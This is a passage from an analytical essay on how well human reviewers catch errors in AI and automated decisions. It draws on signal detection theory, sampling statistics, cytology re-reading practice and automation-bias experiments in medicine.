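A manager who learns that her analysts catch only 20 per cent of errors might tell them to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence, predicts the effect of that instruction. It separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell two kinds of case apart, from her threshold, which is how much evidence she requires before she says yes.

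Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as people's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, provided someone first chooses a standard of fairness. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both sensitivity and response bias.

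Suppose the analyst forms an impression of how likely each proposed decision is to be wrong. Wrong decisions tend to look worse than right ones, but her impressions vary, so those of wrong and right decisions form overlapping bell curves. She objects whenever an impression passes her threshold. Her catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that pass it, and her false-override rate is the share of right decisions that do. If she lowers the threshold, both rates rise.

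Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Its usual name is d-prime, which is not the same as the catch rate d:

*d-prime = z(d) − z(f)*

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the cases below it. For a catch rate of 20 per cent and a false-override rate of 1 per cent, d-prime is −0.842 − (−2.326), or about 1.48.

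Suppose the analysts follow the manager's advice and their false-override rate rises to 5 per cent. With the same sensitivity, z(d) is 1.484 − 1.645, or −0.161, giving a catch rate of about 44 per cent. They now catch 87 errors instead of 40 but overturn 490 right decisions instead of 98. The total number of errors rises to 603, with about eight additional false overrides for each additional error caught.

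Factories face a similar trade-off when they inspect every item. Wheeler (2021), in *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection*, points out that measurement error always leads inspectors to reject some good items and ship some bad ones. Stricter limits are meant to stop more bad items from shipping, but he finds that they are often too expensive to use.

Making the analysts less suspicious barely helps either. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate the best threshold from a person's sensitivity, how often the thing she is looking for occurs, and how good or bad each outcome is. For a d-prime of 1.48 and an error rate of 2 per cent, with a missed error and a false override counted as equally bad, the best threshold gives a false-override rate of about 0.04 per cent. Even then, the analysts would catch about 6 errors and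 add 4, leaving 198.

Full review of this queue would become much more useful only if reviewers had greater sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, say that a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Sterner instructions don't help with any of these. The escalation example has a catch rate of 80 per cent and the same false-override rate of 1 per cent, which requires a d-prime of about 3.17. It therefore assumes that the analysts are much better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and giving them more time might or might not achieve that.

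A catch rate means little without the false-override rate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of the new ones, while another recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also half of the new ones. Both have a d-prime of about 2, meaning they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well. In the face-recognition study, untrained reviewers caught about 80 per cent of false matches at the strictest setting, with a d-prime of about 1. Under the simplest version of the theory, those figures imply that they would wrongly reject about 44 per cent of genuine matches.

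The simplest version assumes that both bell curves have the same spread, but according to the encyclopedia, real data often depart from this. The prediction of 87 catches and 490 false overrides is therefore approximate. The best-threshold calculation is even less reliable because it depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where a small departure makes a large difference.

A reviewer's threshold can also move without a manager's instruction. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words. One group worked without AI, and another could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Three other groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. All three required less evidence before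 declaring a theme present than the group without AI. The group that only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the group without AI. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so a comparison of accuracy would have missed the change.

Some deference to a system is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person who sees a system's verdict does best by requiring less evidence to agree with it than to contradict it. But good use of a recommendation should also help people tell the cases apart, and Benk and Miller found no significant improvement in this ability. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people with more task knowledge had greater sensitivity but did not have a different threshold. The participants were lay people solving word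 puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals. They also weren't checking finished decisions, so the experiment can't show how far an analyst's threshold for objecting would move.

### Why correction becomes harder after a decision takes effect

The examples are based on the assumption that every error a reviewer identifies gets corrected. Gaube and colleagues distinguish noticing a problem from intervening. Whether a reviewer intervenes depends on their authority, skill and willingness, and on the effort, money and loss of reputation the change would involve.

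*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, varies detection and correction separately. Software flags suspected errors, and a person then tries to correct them. When AI-flagged review is combined with ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions reach the target if reviewers correct 60 per cent of the real errors flagged to them, and 27 reach it if reviewers correct all of them. Failed corrections still use up review time. In this design, they also do slightly more harm than missed flags, because a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, while an unflagged one still might.

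Prove AI argues, in the formula's terms, that k falls as an asset's valuation moves from draft to ledger to published accounts, because the reviewer stops asking whether it is right and starts asking whether it is wrong enough to undo. Suppose a specialist values a fund's stake in a private company at $50 million, and a reviewer concludes that it should be $48.5 million. If the valuation is still a draft, the specialist can simply change it. If it is already in the ledger, the change needs only a journal entry and an explanation.

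After publication, the reviewer may recognise an error of $1.5 million and still let it stand, even if nobody has told her to be lenient, so k falls while d stays the same. Prove AI adds that a figure nobody challenged at earlier stages starts to look approved, although the lack of challenge is no evidence that it was right.

This argument has not been confirmed empirically. Testing it would be hard, because a firm would need a record of the errors that reviewers noticed and decided to leave alone.

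The same reluctance to make late changes can also stop mistaken corrections, so it does the most harm where reviewers are good at catching errors. If only a quarter of objections take effect after publication, whether they are valid or not, review in the main example would correct 10 errors and add about 25, leaving about 215 instead of 258. With a catch rate of 80 per cent, however, the number of remaining errors would rise from 138 to about 185.

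### Purposes that error counts leave out

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still want a person to review every decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists roles for a human in the loop besides improving accuracy, including giving reasons for decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected, being the accountable party, and usefully slowing a system down.

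The prospect of review may also lead engineers to build a system more carefully and make applicants less inclined to submit false information. This deterrence would lower e, so the formula can include it if someone estimates what the base error rate would have been without review. In the main example, deterrence would have to reduce the software's errors from 200 to about 127 to make up for the harm that the analysts do. A promised human check could also raise e, by making an agency willing to buy worse software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they give governments a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms.

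Assigning responsibility is valuable when the responsible person can change the outcome. An analyst who signs 10,000 decisions is named as responsible for all of them, including the 160 errors she missed. Green argues that such arrangements let agencies and vendors shift the blame for an algorithm's harms onto the people who operate it. A bank that wants real accountability also has to hold someone responsible for the software, the size of the queue and the time allowed for each alert.

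The case for a hearing is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the software. Green describes a long-standing principle that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, and a concern that people affected by automated decisions often cannot inspect or challenge them. A woman who loses her benefits may reasonably want to explain her situation to somebody who has to answer her, even if the original decision was right. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary doesn't give her that opportunity. The agency would have to record whether claimants could put their case to the reviewer and whether they received an answer to find out if review provides a hearing.

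## What a reviewed sample shows about decisions nobody reviewed

The formula for remaining errors needs the base error rate, and a bank cannot find that rate in its logs. Under sampling review and exception escalation, nobody has looked at most of the decisions. The bank can still estimate how many of the unreviewed decisions are wrong by having people check a random sample of them.

The selection has to be random. If every decision has the same chance of entering the sample, wrong decisions appear in it about as often as they do in the whole queue, and the bank can calculate how far off the result might be by chance. The bank can't do that with the first 200 decisions of the quarter, or with 200 that looked interesting.

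### Sample size and tolerable error rate

Prove AI illustrates sampling with supplier invoices. Software reads 40,000 invoices in a quarter and matches them to orders and receipts, and a person checks 200. Suppose she finds no errors. If a share p of all the invoices is wrong, the chance that 200 chosen at random are all correct is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 13 per cent if p is 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent if p is 3 per cent. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence against an error rate of 1 per cent and strong evidence against one of 3 per cent.

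By convention, statisticians draw the line at the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5 per cent of the time. For a sample of n decisions, that means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

*95 per cent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three, and it is accurate enough for samples larger than about 30. For 200 clean invoices the bound is 1.5 per cent, so as many as 600 of the 40,000 could still be wrong. The size of the queue hardly affects the bound as long as the sample is a small part of the queue. One error among the 200 would raise the bound to about 2.4 per cent.

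A firm can also start from the error rate it is willing to tolerate and calculate the sample it needs. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes 300 error-free invoices, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. Prove AI says that most accounts-payable departments instead check as many invoices as their staff have time for, often without a written tolerable error rate. It offers no data for this, but a department that hasn't set a tolerable rate cannot judge whether 200 invoices are enough.

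The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also does not connect the sample to an error target. It calls for "a defined sample rate (e.g., 10% of the total)" and for samples that include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. At 10 per cent, an office that made 500 decisions would check 50, and finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. An office that made 40,000 would check 4,000, and finding no errors would rule out rates above 0.075 per cent. The first office may be checking far too few decisions, and the second far more than it needs to.

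### When the reviewer misses errors

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. Medical researchers apply the same rule to trials that record no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

A reviewer with a catch rate of d reports an error only if the decision is wrong and she notices. The chance of that is p × d for each sampled decision, so the bound becomes:

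*95 per cent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)*

| Catch rate | Bound from 200 decisions with no errors found | Sample needed for a bound of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 50% | 3% | 400 |
| 20% | 7.5% | 1,000 |

Review depth therefore matters in sampling too. Suppose a reviewer has time either to skim 200 invoices with a catch rate of 30 per cent or to check 100 carefully with a catch rate of 80 per cent. If she finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5 per cent with skimming and 3.75 per cent with careful checking.

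As the catch rate approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and a clean sample provides no useful evidence. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated check whose catch rate came close to zero. It passed all 100 test conversations in one batch from their company's software agent, which takes food and drink orders, but people who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 defects. The check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so it could not report that the agent had wrongly treated an item as being in the cart. The test conversations over-represented difficult orders, so the defects would probably be rarer among ordinary customers.

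Careful human readers miss defects as well. When two annotators independently read 80 of the company's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. Zhang and colleagues attributed seven of the eight disagreements to one annotator missing a real defect.

### Correcting the estimate for both kinds of mistake

Reviewers who check a sample also flag some decisions that were right. The flagged share is then too low as an estimate of the error rate because of the missed errors, and too high because of the false alarms. Solving the flagged-share formula for the error rate corrects for both:

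*Estimated error rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)*

As before, d is the catch rate and f is the false-override rate. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose reviewers flag 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen alerts, or 3 per cent, and are known to catch half of all errors and to reject 1 per cent of correct decisions (the false-override rate). The estimated error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.50 − 0.01), or about 4.1 per cent. If the false-override rate were 2 per cent, the estimate would drop to 2.1 per cent, and at 3 per cent it would be zero. When errors are rare, a small mistake about the false-override rate can change the estimate greatly.

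A bank has to estimate d and f from cases whose correct answer it already knows, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, faced the same problem with language models that grade other models' answers. With s for the flagged share, e for the estimated error rate, and m₀ and m₁ for the number of known right and known wrong cases, their variance is:

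*[s(1 − s) ÷ n + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + e² × d(1 − d) ÷ m₁] ÷ (d − f)²*

The first term comes from the sample, and the other two from the known cases. If the bank had measured its reviewers on 500 right alerts and 50 wrong ones, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run from about 1 to 7 per cent. Treating d and f as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 2 to 6 per cent.

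The estimate is less certain when reviewers catch fewer errors, because the denominator is smaller. If the catch rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent, the same uncertainty in the flagged share would produce an interval about 2.6 times as wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against using the estimator indiscriminately. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so it was still unclear which condition scored higher.

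The formula also gives a negative error rate whenever the flagged share is smaller than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports such results as zero. The language model in that study had a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, and a bank whose reviewers did no better could not measure an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent with any confidence. The bank could have a senior colleague check every flag. If she removes all the false alarms without dismissing any real errors, f is zero, and the error rate is the confirmed share divided by the catch rate.

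The correction also assumes that reviewers do as well on the sample as they did on the known cases. If the known errors were obvious and those in the queue are subtle, the bank will overestimate the reviewers' catch rate and therefore underestimate the number of errors.

### Errors that share a cause

A tired clerk makes typing mistakes more or less at random, but software that misreads the tax field on one supplier's layout will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. Suppose 80 of the 40,000 invoices use such a layout and all 80 are wrong. A random sample of 200 gives each invoice a 1 in 200 chance of being selected, so the chance of catching at least one of the 80 is 1 − (1 − 1/200)⁸⁰, or about 33 per cent. Doubling the sample to 400 raises that chance to about 55 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes a sample of nearly 1,500.

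Those are the chances that a sample contains a faulty invoice. A reviewer who catches half the faulty invoices she sees would find at least one in only about 18 per cent of samples of 200. If she doesn't know what that supplier's tax field should contain, she would probably miss every one.

If a sample is selected at random, its error rate can soundly be projected onto the whole queue, however the errors are arranged. Prove AI goes too far in arguing that this projection is sound only when errors occur independently. Eighty scattered errors would be just as hard to find as 80 in one layout. If three of 200 sampled invoices are wrong, the best estimate for the whole queue is 1.5 per cent, whether those invoices came from one supplier or three.

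Three errors from the same layout suggest that this supplier's invoices are mostly wrong and the rest mostly right. The firm should therefore pull every invoice with that layout, since a larger random sample would reveal the problem more slowly. Better still, the firm can look for clusters from the start by checking one invoice from each layout. With 300 layouts, 300 checks would put every consistently faulty layout in front of a reviewer.

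Errors can also cluster in time, for instance after a software update. If the update came in the last of thirteen weeks, a sample of 200 spread over the quarter would include about 15 invoices from that week. Even if all 15 were right, the error rate since the update could be as high as 18 per cent.

Independence matters if the firm selects invoices in groups. Checking ten invoices from each of twenty suppliers gives 200 checks, but these may provide little more information than checking one from each if each supplier's invoices are all right or all wrong. Because comparisons within one paper are related, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recalculates its results 10,000 times from random selections of whole papers. The spread of those results gives a more realistic interval than treating every comparison as independent would.

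### Stratified samples and their weights

In a stratified sample, the firm divides the queue into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Risk-based sampling usually draws more heavily from the groups where errors are more likely or do more harm. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the raw error rate in the sample is no longer a reliable estimate of the error rate in the whole queue.

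Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 invoices have unfamiliar layouts and 38,000 have familiar ones. Reviewers check 100 of each and find 10 wrong in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw rate is 11 out of 200, or 5.5 per cent. To recover the overall rate, the firm has to multiply each error by the number of invoices it represents:

*Weight = decisions in the group ÷ decisions sampled from the group*

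Each unfamiliar invoice in the sample stands for 20 invoices, and each familiar one for 380. The estimated number of errors is 10 × 20 + 1 × 380, or 580, which is 1.45 per cent of the queue. Almost two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single familiar invoice. If the reviewer had found no error in that invoice, the estimate would have been 0.5 per cent. A firm that mainly wants to know the overall rate should therefore not neglect its large, low-risk group.

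In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used weights to audit AI systems that made a series of decisions about each of 300 patient cases. A language model rated every decision. The researchers then grouped the 1,289 case histories by whether the model rated the final diagnosis acceptable, any earlier decision clinically unacceptable, and any earlier decision potentially unsafe. They drew 300 histories, taking at least two from each group where possible and giving double weight to groups with unacceptable or potentially unsafe decisions when allocating the rest. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds scored every decision in the sample, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

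Each sampled history was weighted by the size of its group divided by the number drawn from that group. The weighted share of decisions that the clinicians judged potentially unsafe was 23.5 per cent, compared with the language model's figure of 50.0 per cent. The sample included histories that the model had cleared, so the clinicians could find errors it had missed as well as its false alarms.

The estimates are still imprecise. In the hospital group, 55.2 per cent of the histories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis contained a potentially unsafe decision, with an interval from 42.9 to 66.9 per cent. Weights also can't correct doubtful reference answers. The annotators' agreement on harm was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

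### Sampling the cases that the software cleared

Under exception escalation, analysts find errors only among the cases they receive. In the earlier example, the software escalated 1,000 of 10,000 alerts, including 120 of the 200 it had decided wrongly. The analysts flagged about 105, and the Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts that to the true number, 120. The correction does not estimate how many of the other 9,000 alerts were wrong. The analysts' records would look the same if none of those were wrong, meaning the escalation rule missed no errors, or if 900 were wrong, meaning it missed 88 per cent of all errors.

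To estimate the miss rate, the bank needs a random sample of cleared alerts. Suppose experienced investigators rework 300 of them and find 3 errors, missing none. That 1 per cent error rate implies 90 errors among the 9,000 and a miss rate of 90 ÷ (90 + 120), or 43 per cent. The true figure in the example is 40 per cent, but an estimate based on three errors is rough, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 13 to 68 per cent. To show that the rule misses fewer than a tenth of errors, the investigators would have to rework about 1,800 cleared alerts without finding an error.

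Reviewing a sample of cleared cases is hard to justify in a budget because, as Prove AI notes, the work clears no backlog and usually finds almost nothing. Auditors may not notice that it is missing. An escalated case has a reviewer's name and reasons attached, while a cleared case has only a processing record. An auditor who samples escalated cases therefore sees the best-documented part of the queue and will generally find it in good order.

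Chen and colleagues sent 23.0 per cent of the 1,372 decisions in their study to a senior physician because the annotators disagreed widely or disputed a critical action. They also had senior physicians review a random tenth of the remainder. The physicians moved 2.0 per cent of that tenth across one of the study's thresholds for an unacceptable or unsafe decision. That is about two of some 106 decisions, so the true share among all the decisions that were not referred could be nearly 7 per cent. Without this small check, the study would have had no evidence on what its referral rule missed.

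### The ten per cent re-reading of cervical smears

In US medical laboratories, a cytotechnologist, a technician who examines cells under a microscope, reads each cervical smear and refers suspicious ones to a pathologist. Federal rules require a qualified person to re-read at least 10 per cent of the cases that these technicians call negative. The queue works like exception escalation, except that a person makes the first decision instead of a machine.

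New York applies the 10 per cent to each cytotechnologist separately. Under the state standard from the Wadsworth Center (2016), the sample is selected randomly from the total caseload and includes patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. CAP Today reports that, under the College of American Pathologists' checklist, the re-read should also include smears that followed a positive test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Adding high-risk patients should help find more missed disease, but a laboratory that deliberately over-represents them must weight its results, or it will misjudge how often its staff miss abnormalities.

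Re-reading is poor at finding missed abnormalities. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most laboratories that used re-reading to measure their own performance claimed to detect well over 95 per cent of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found that the rate was around 80 per cent. They attribute the gap mainly to the re-reader. In an earlier trial, re-reading caught only 30 per cent of missed abnormalities when even the mildest category counted, and none when only more severe categories did.

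Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and its technicians detect 80. If a second reader re-read all the negatives with a catch rate of 30 per cent, she would find 6 of the 20 missed smears, and the laboratory would conclude that it had detected 80 out of 86, or 93 per cent. Re-reading a tenth of the negatives and multiplying the number found by ten would also give 6 on average. Dividing the 6 by 0.3 would recover the missing 20, but the laboratory could not learn the catch rate from the negatives, because it does not know which of them are abnormal.

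Rapid prescreening can be used to estimate how many abnormal smears a full reading misses. At McGill University's hospital laboratory, a technician looked at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds before a colleague, who did not know the result, read it in full. Pathologists made the final diagnosis whenever either had found something. The laboratory then divided the full reading's apparent miss rate by the share of abnormal smears that the quick look had caught. Across 51,792 smears, the corrected detection rate for full readings was 85 per cent in one eight-month period and 88 per cent in the next, with individual technicians ranging from 64 to 100 per cent. These figures may still be too high, because a smear missed in a full reading is probably also harder than average to catch in a quick look.

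When Wales's screening programme began in 1999, every laboratory there was giving all normal or inadequate slides a rapid second look, according to *Technological advances*, a history of the programme. The recommended time was 60 seconds a slide, but laboratories varied in the time they spent until the programme standardised the practice. The argument for the method was that it prevented missed cases as effectively as re-reading 10 per cent of slides at normal speed. If the slow re-read catches 30 per cent of the errors in a tenth of the slides, a quick look at all of them needs to catch only 3 per cent to find as many, which favours the quick look if the aim is to rescue patients. But estimating how many errors remain still requires knowing the catch rate. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* calls rapid review an "unverified reference test"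 because it depends on the reviewer's expertise and nobody confirms the result by examining tissue.

A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by testing the patient again. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes a programme in Manchester that retested a sample of women three months after a negative result, soon enough to assume that their condition had not changed. The researchers scaled up the number of positive retests to estimate how many cases the first test had missed among all the women with negative results. Their calculation ignored false positives, so it could overstate the number of missed cases, while any abnormality that the second test also missed would lower the estimate.

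## Experiments in which people reviewed every case

Researchers running an experiment can choose cases with known answers and decide which ones the software gets wrong, whereas a cytology laboratory doesn't know which of its smears are abnormal. Each participant also judges every case before anything takes effect, so review coverage and pre-effect coverage are both 1.0 by design, and a person had the chance to stop any error that remains.

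### Heart sounds judged with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that they were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

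Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Requiring an initial answer is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help physicians catch the AI's errors.

Across both groups, the physicians' final answers were right for 81 per cent of the first ten recordings and 58 per cent of the last ten. Guessing would have been right for 50 per cent. The recordings had not become harder, since the judge-first group's unaided first answers showed no significant decline over the session. For the last thirty recordings, physicians who had seen the AI's advice resisted some of the bad advice and did better than the AI alone. But their answers were worse than the unaided first answers, so they would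 have done better without the advice.

In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a physician was right exactly when she rejected the AI's answer. The 58 per cent is therefore a catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that physicians rejected. In the first block, physicians also rejected right answers. The AI alone made one error in ten, and the physicians averaged almost two. Their false-override rate, the share of right answers they rejected, must have been about 10 per cent if they never caught the AI's one error and about 21 per cent if they always caught it. When one decision in ten is wrong, review adds errors overall unless the false-override rate is at most a ninth of the catch rate. The physicians' false-override rate was above that limit whatever their catch rate was.

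Few physicians noticed the decline. After the session, 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI was getting everything wrong by then. Physicians' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

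The blocks always came in the same order, so the study can't rule out an effect of order. Fatigue seems unlikely to explain the judge-first group's results, because their unaided accuracy held steady. Simple confusion over the mismatched displays also seems unlikely to explain them, because these physicians saw the same displays when they gave their unaided answers. The mismatch may still have changed how they treated the AI's advice. A real fault would rarely take a system from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a smaller or intermittent fault could be harder to notice.

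### Measuring reliance in both directions

Experimenters often report reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because a single figure mixes the ability to accept right answers with the ability to reject wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, accuracy when the AI is wrong is the catch rate, and accuracy when the AI is right is one minus the false-override rate. If there are more than two, accuracy when the AI is wrong may understate the catch rate, because reviewers sometimes reject the AI's wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

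Neither figure shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes mistakes trainees would have made without the AI.

To separate the two, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before she saw the advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of the medical literature, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and then counting the changes from right to wrong as well as those from wrong to right. Three measures follow from such a record:

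- The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the AI's answer.
- *Reliance on right advice* is the share of cases in which she adopts the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right and she was initially wrong.
- *Self-reliance against wrong advice* is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where the AI was wrong and she was initially right.

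Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both of the last two are high. The switching rate can't measure how appropriate reliance is. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two physicians each start with 75 right answers, 60 of them on cases the AI also gets right. Each physician initially disagrees with the AI on 35 cases, switches to its answer on 23 of them, and keeps every answer that matches the AI's.

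| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (of 15) | 9 | 5 |
| Switching rate | 66% | 66% |
| Reliance on right advice | 70% | 90% |
| Self-reliance against wrong advice | 40% | 67% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 88% |

Physician A ends up exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so her review does not improve accuracy. Physician B's review adds eight correct answers.

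Comparing accuracy before and after the advice can also hide how people used it. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound and decided whether to recommend a biopsy. They were right 69.8 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's assessment and 69.2 per cent afterwards. Perhaps hardly anyone changed a recommendation, or perhaps the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. A hospital would want to respond differently in each case, because its staff are ignoring the software in the first and following it indiscriminately in the second.

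Some researchers measure harmful changes directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports on a study from Milan that gave radiologists deliberately wrong recommendations and examined how often they changed their decisions. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases.

Asking for a first answer makes every participant judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, which people at work may not do. The alternative is to show people the same cases twice, once without the AI and once with it, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember the cases.

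### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a chance to come to trust the system. They were wrong for 12 of the next 40.

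| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Suggestions that were too high swayed inexperienced radiologists more, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

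These comparisons are between mammograms with correct suggestions and mammograms with incorrect ones. They don't show how well the same radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms with no suggestion, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

A British study from 2026 made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 per cent without the tool and 39 per cent with it, so the share they missed roughly doubled.

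The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. One possible explanation is that low suspicion scores reassured the readers. The tool showed a score from 0 to 100 beside each mark, and it marked anything that scored 10 or more. On one normal mammogram, it displayed marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there without the tool, but only two did with it. If the low scores did reassure them, the tool gave useful information even though its marks counted as errors. Familiarity with the cases may also have helped,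 because the readers always reviewed them without the tool first.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the tool and 0.47 without it, a difference of about 6 per cent, and each fixation was about 4 per cent shorter with the tool. This fits the idea that they searched less carefully, but the changes seem too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity unless readers also interpreted what they saw differently.

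A missing mark may be more dangerous than a false one because it gives the reviewer nothing to check, as with the draft that left out the stallholder's outgoing transfers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives some support for this. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. In 30 readings of scans with these false marks, very experienced readers called 19 unremarkable both with and without the AI. For inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 without the AI to 7 with it. An expert who sees a false mark can look at the spot and recognise a harmless variation. But the groups were very small, and the scans, tasks and tools differ too much from those in the British study for a strict comparison.

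### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve that independent experts had confirmed. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases. With the AI's help, they agreed with each other more and finished faster, but their reporting patterns changed little, particularly among the most experienced. Together with the mammography results, this suggests that experience makes people less responsive to advice in general, which protects patients from the AI's mistakes but also deprives them of its correct diagnoses.

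People also often disregarded the advice in the largest of these experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers prevent discrimination (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

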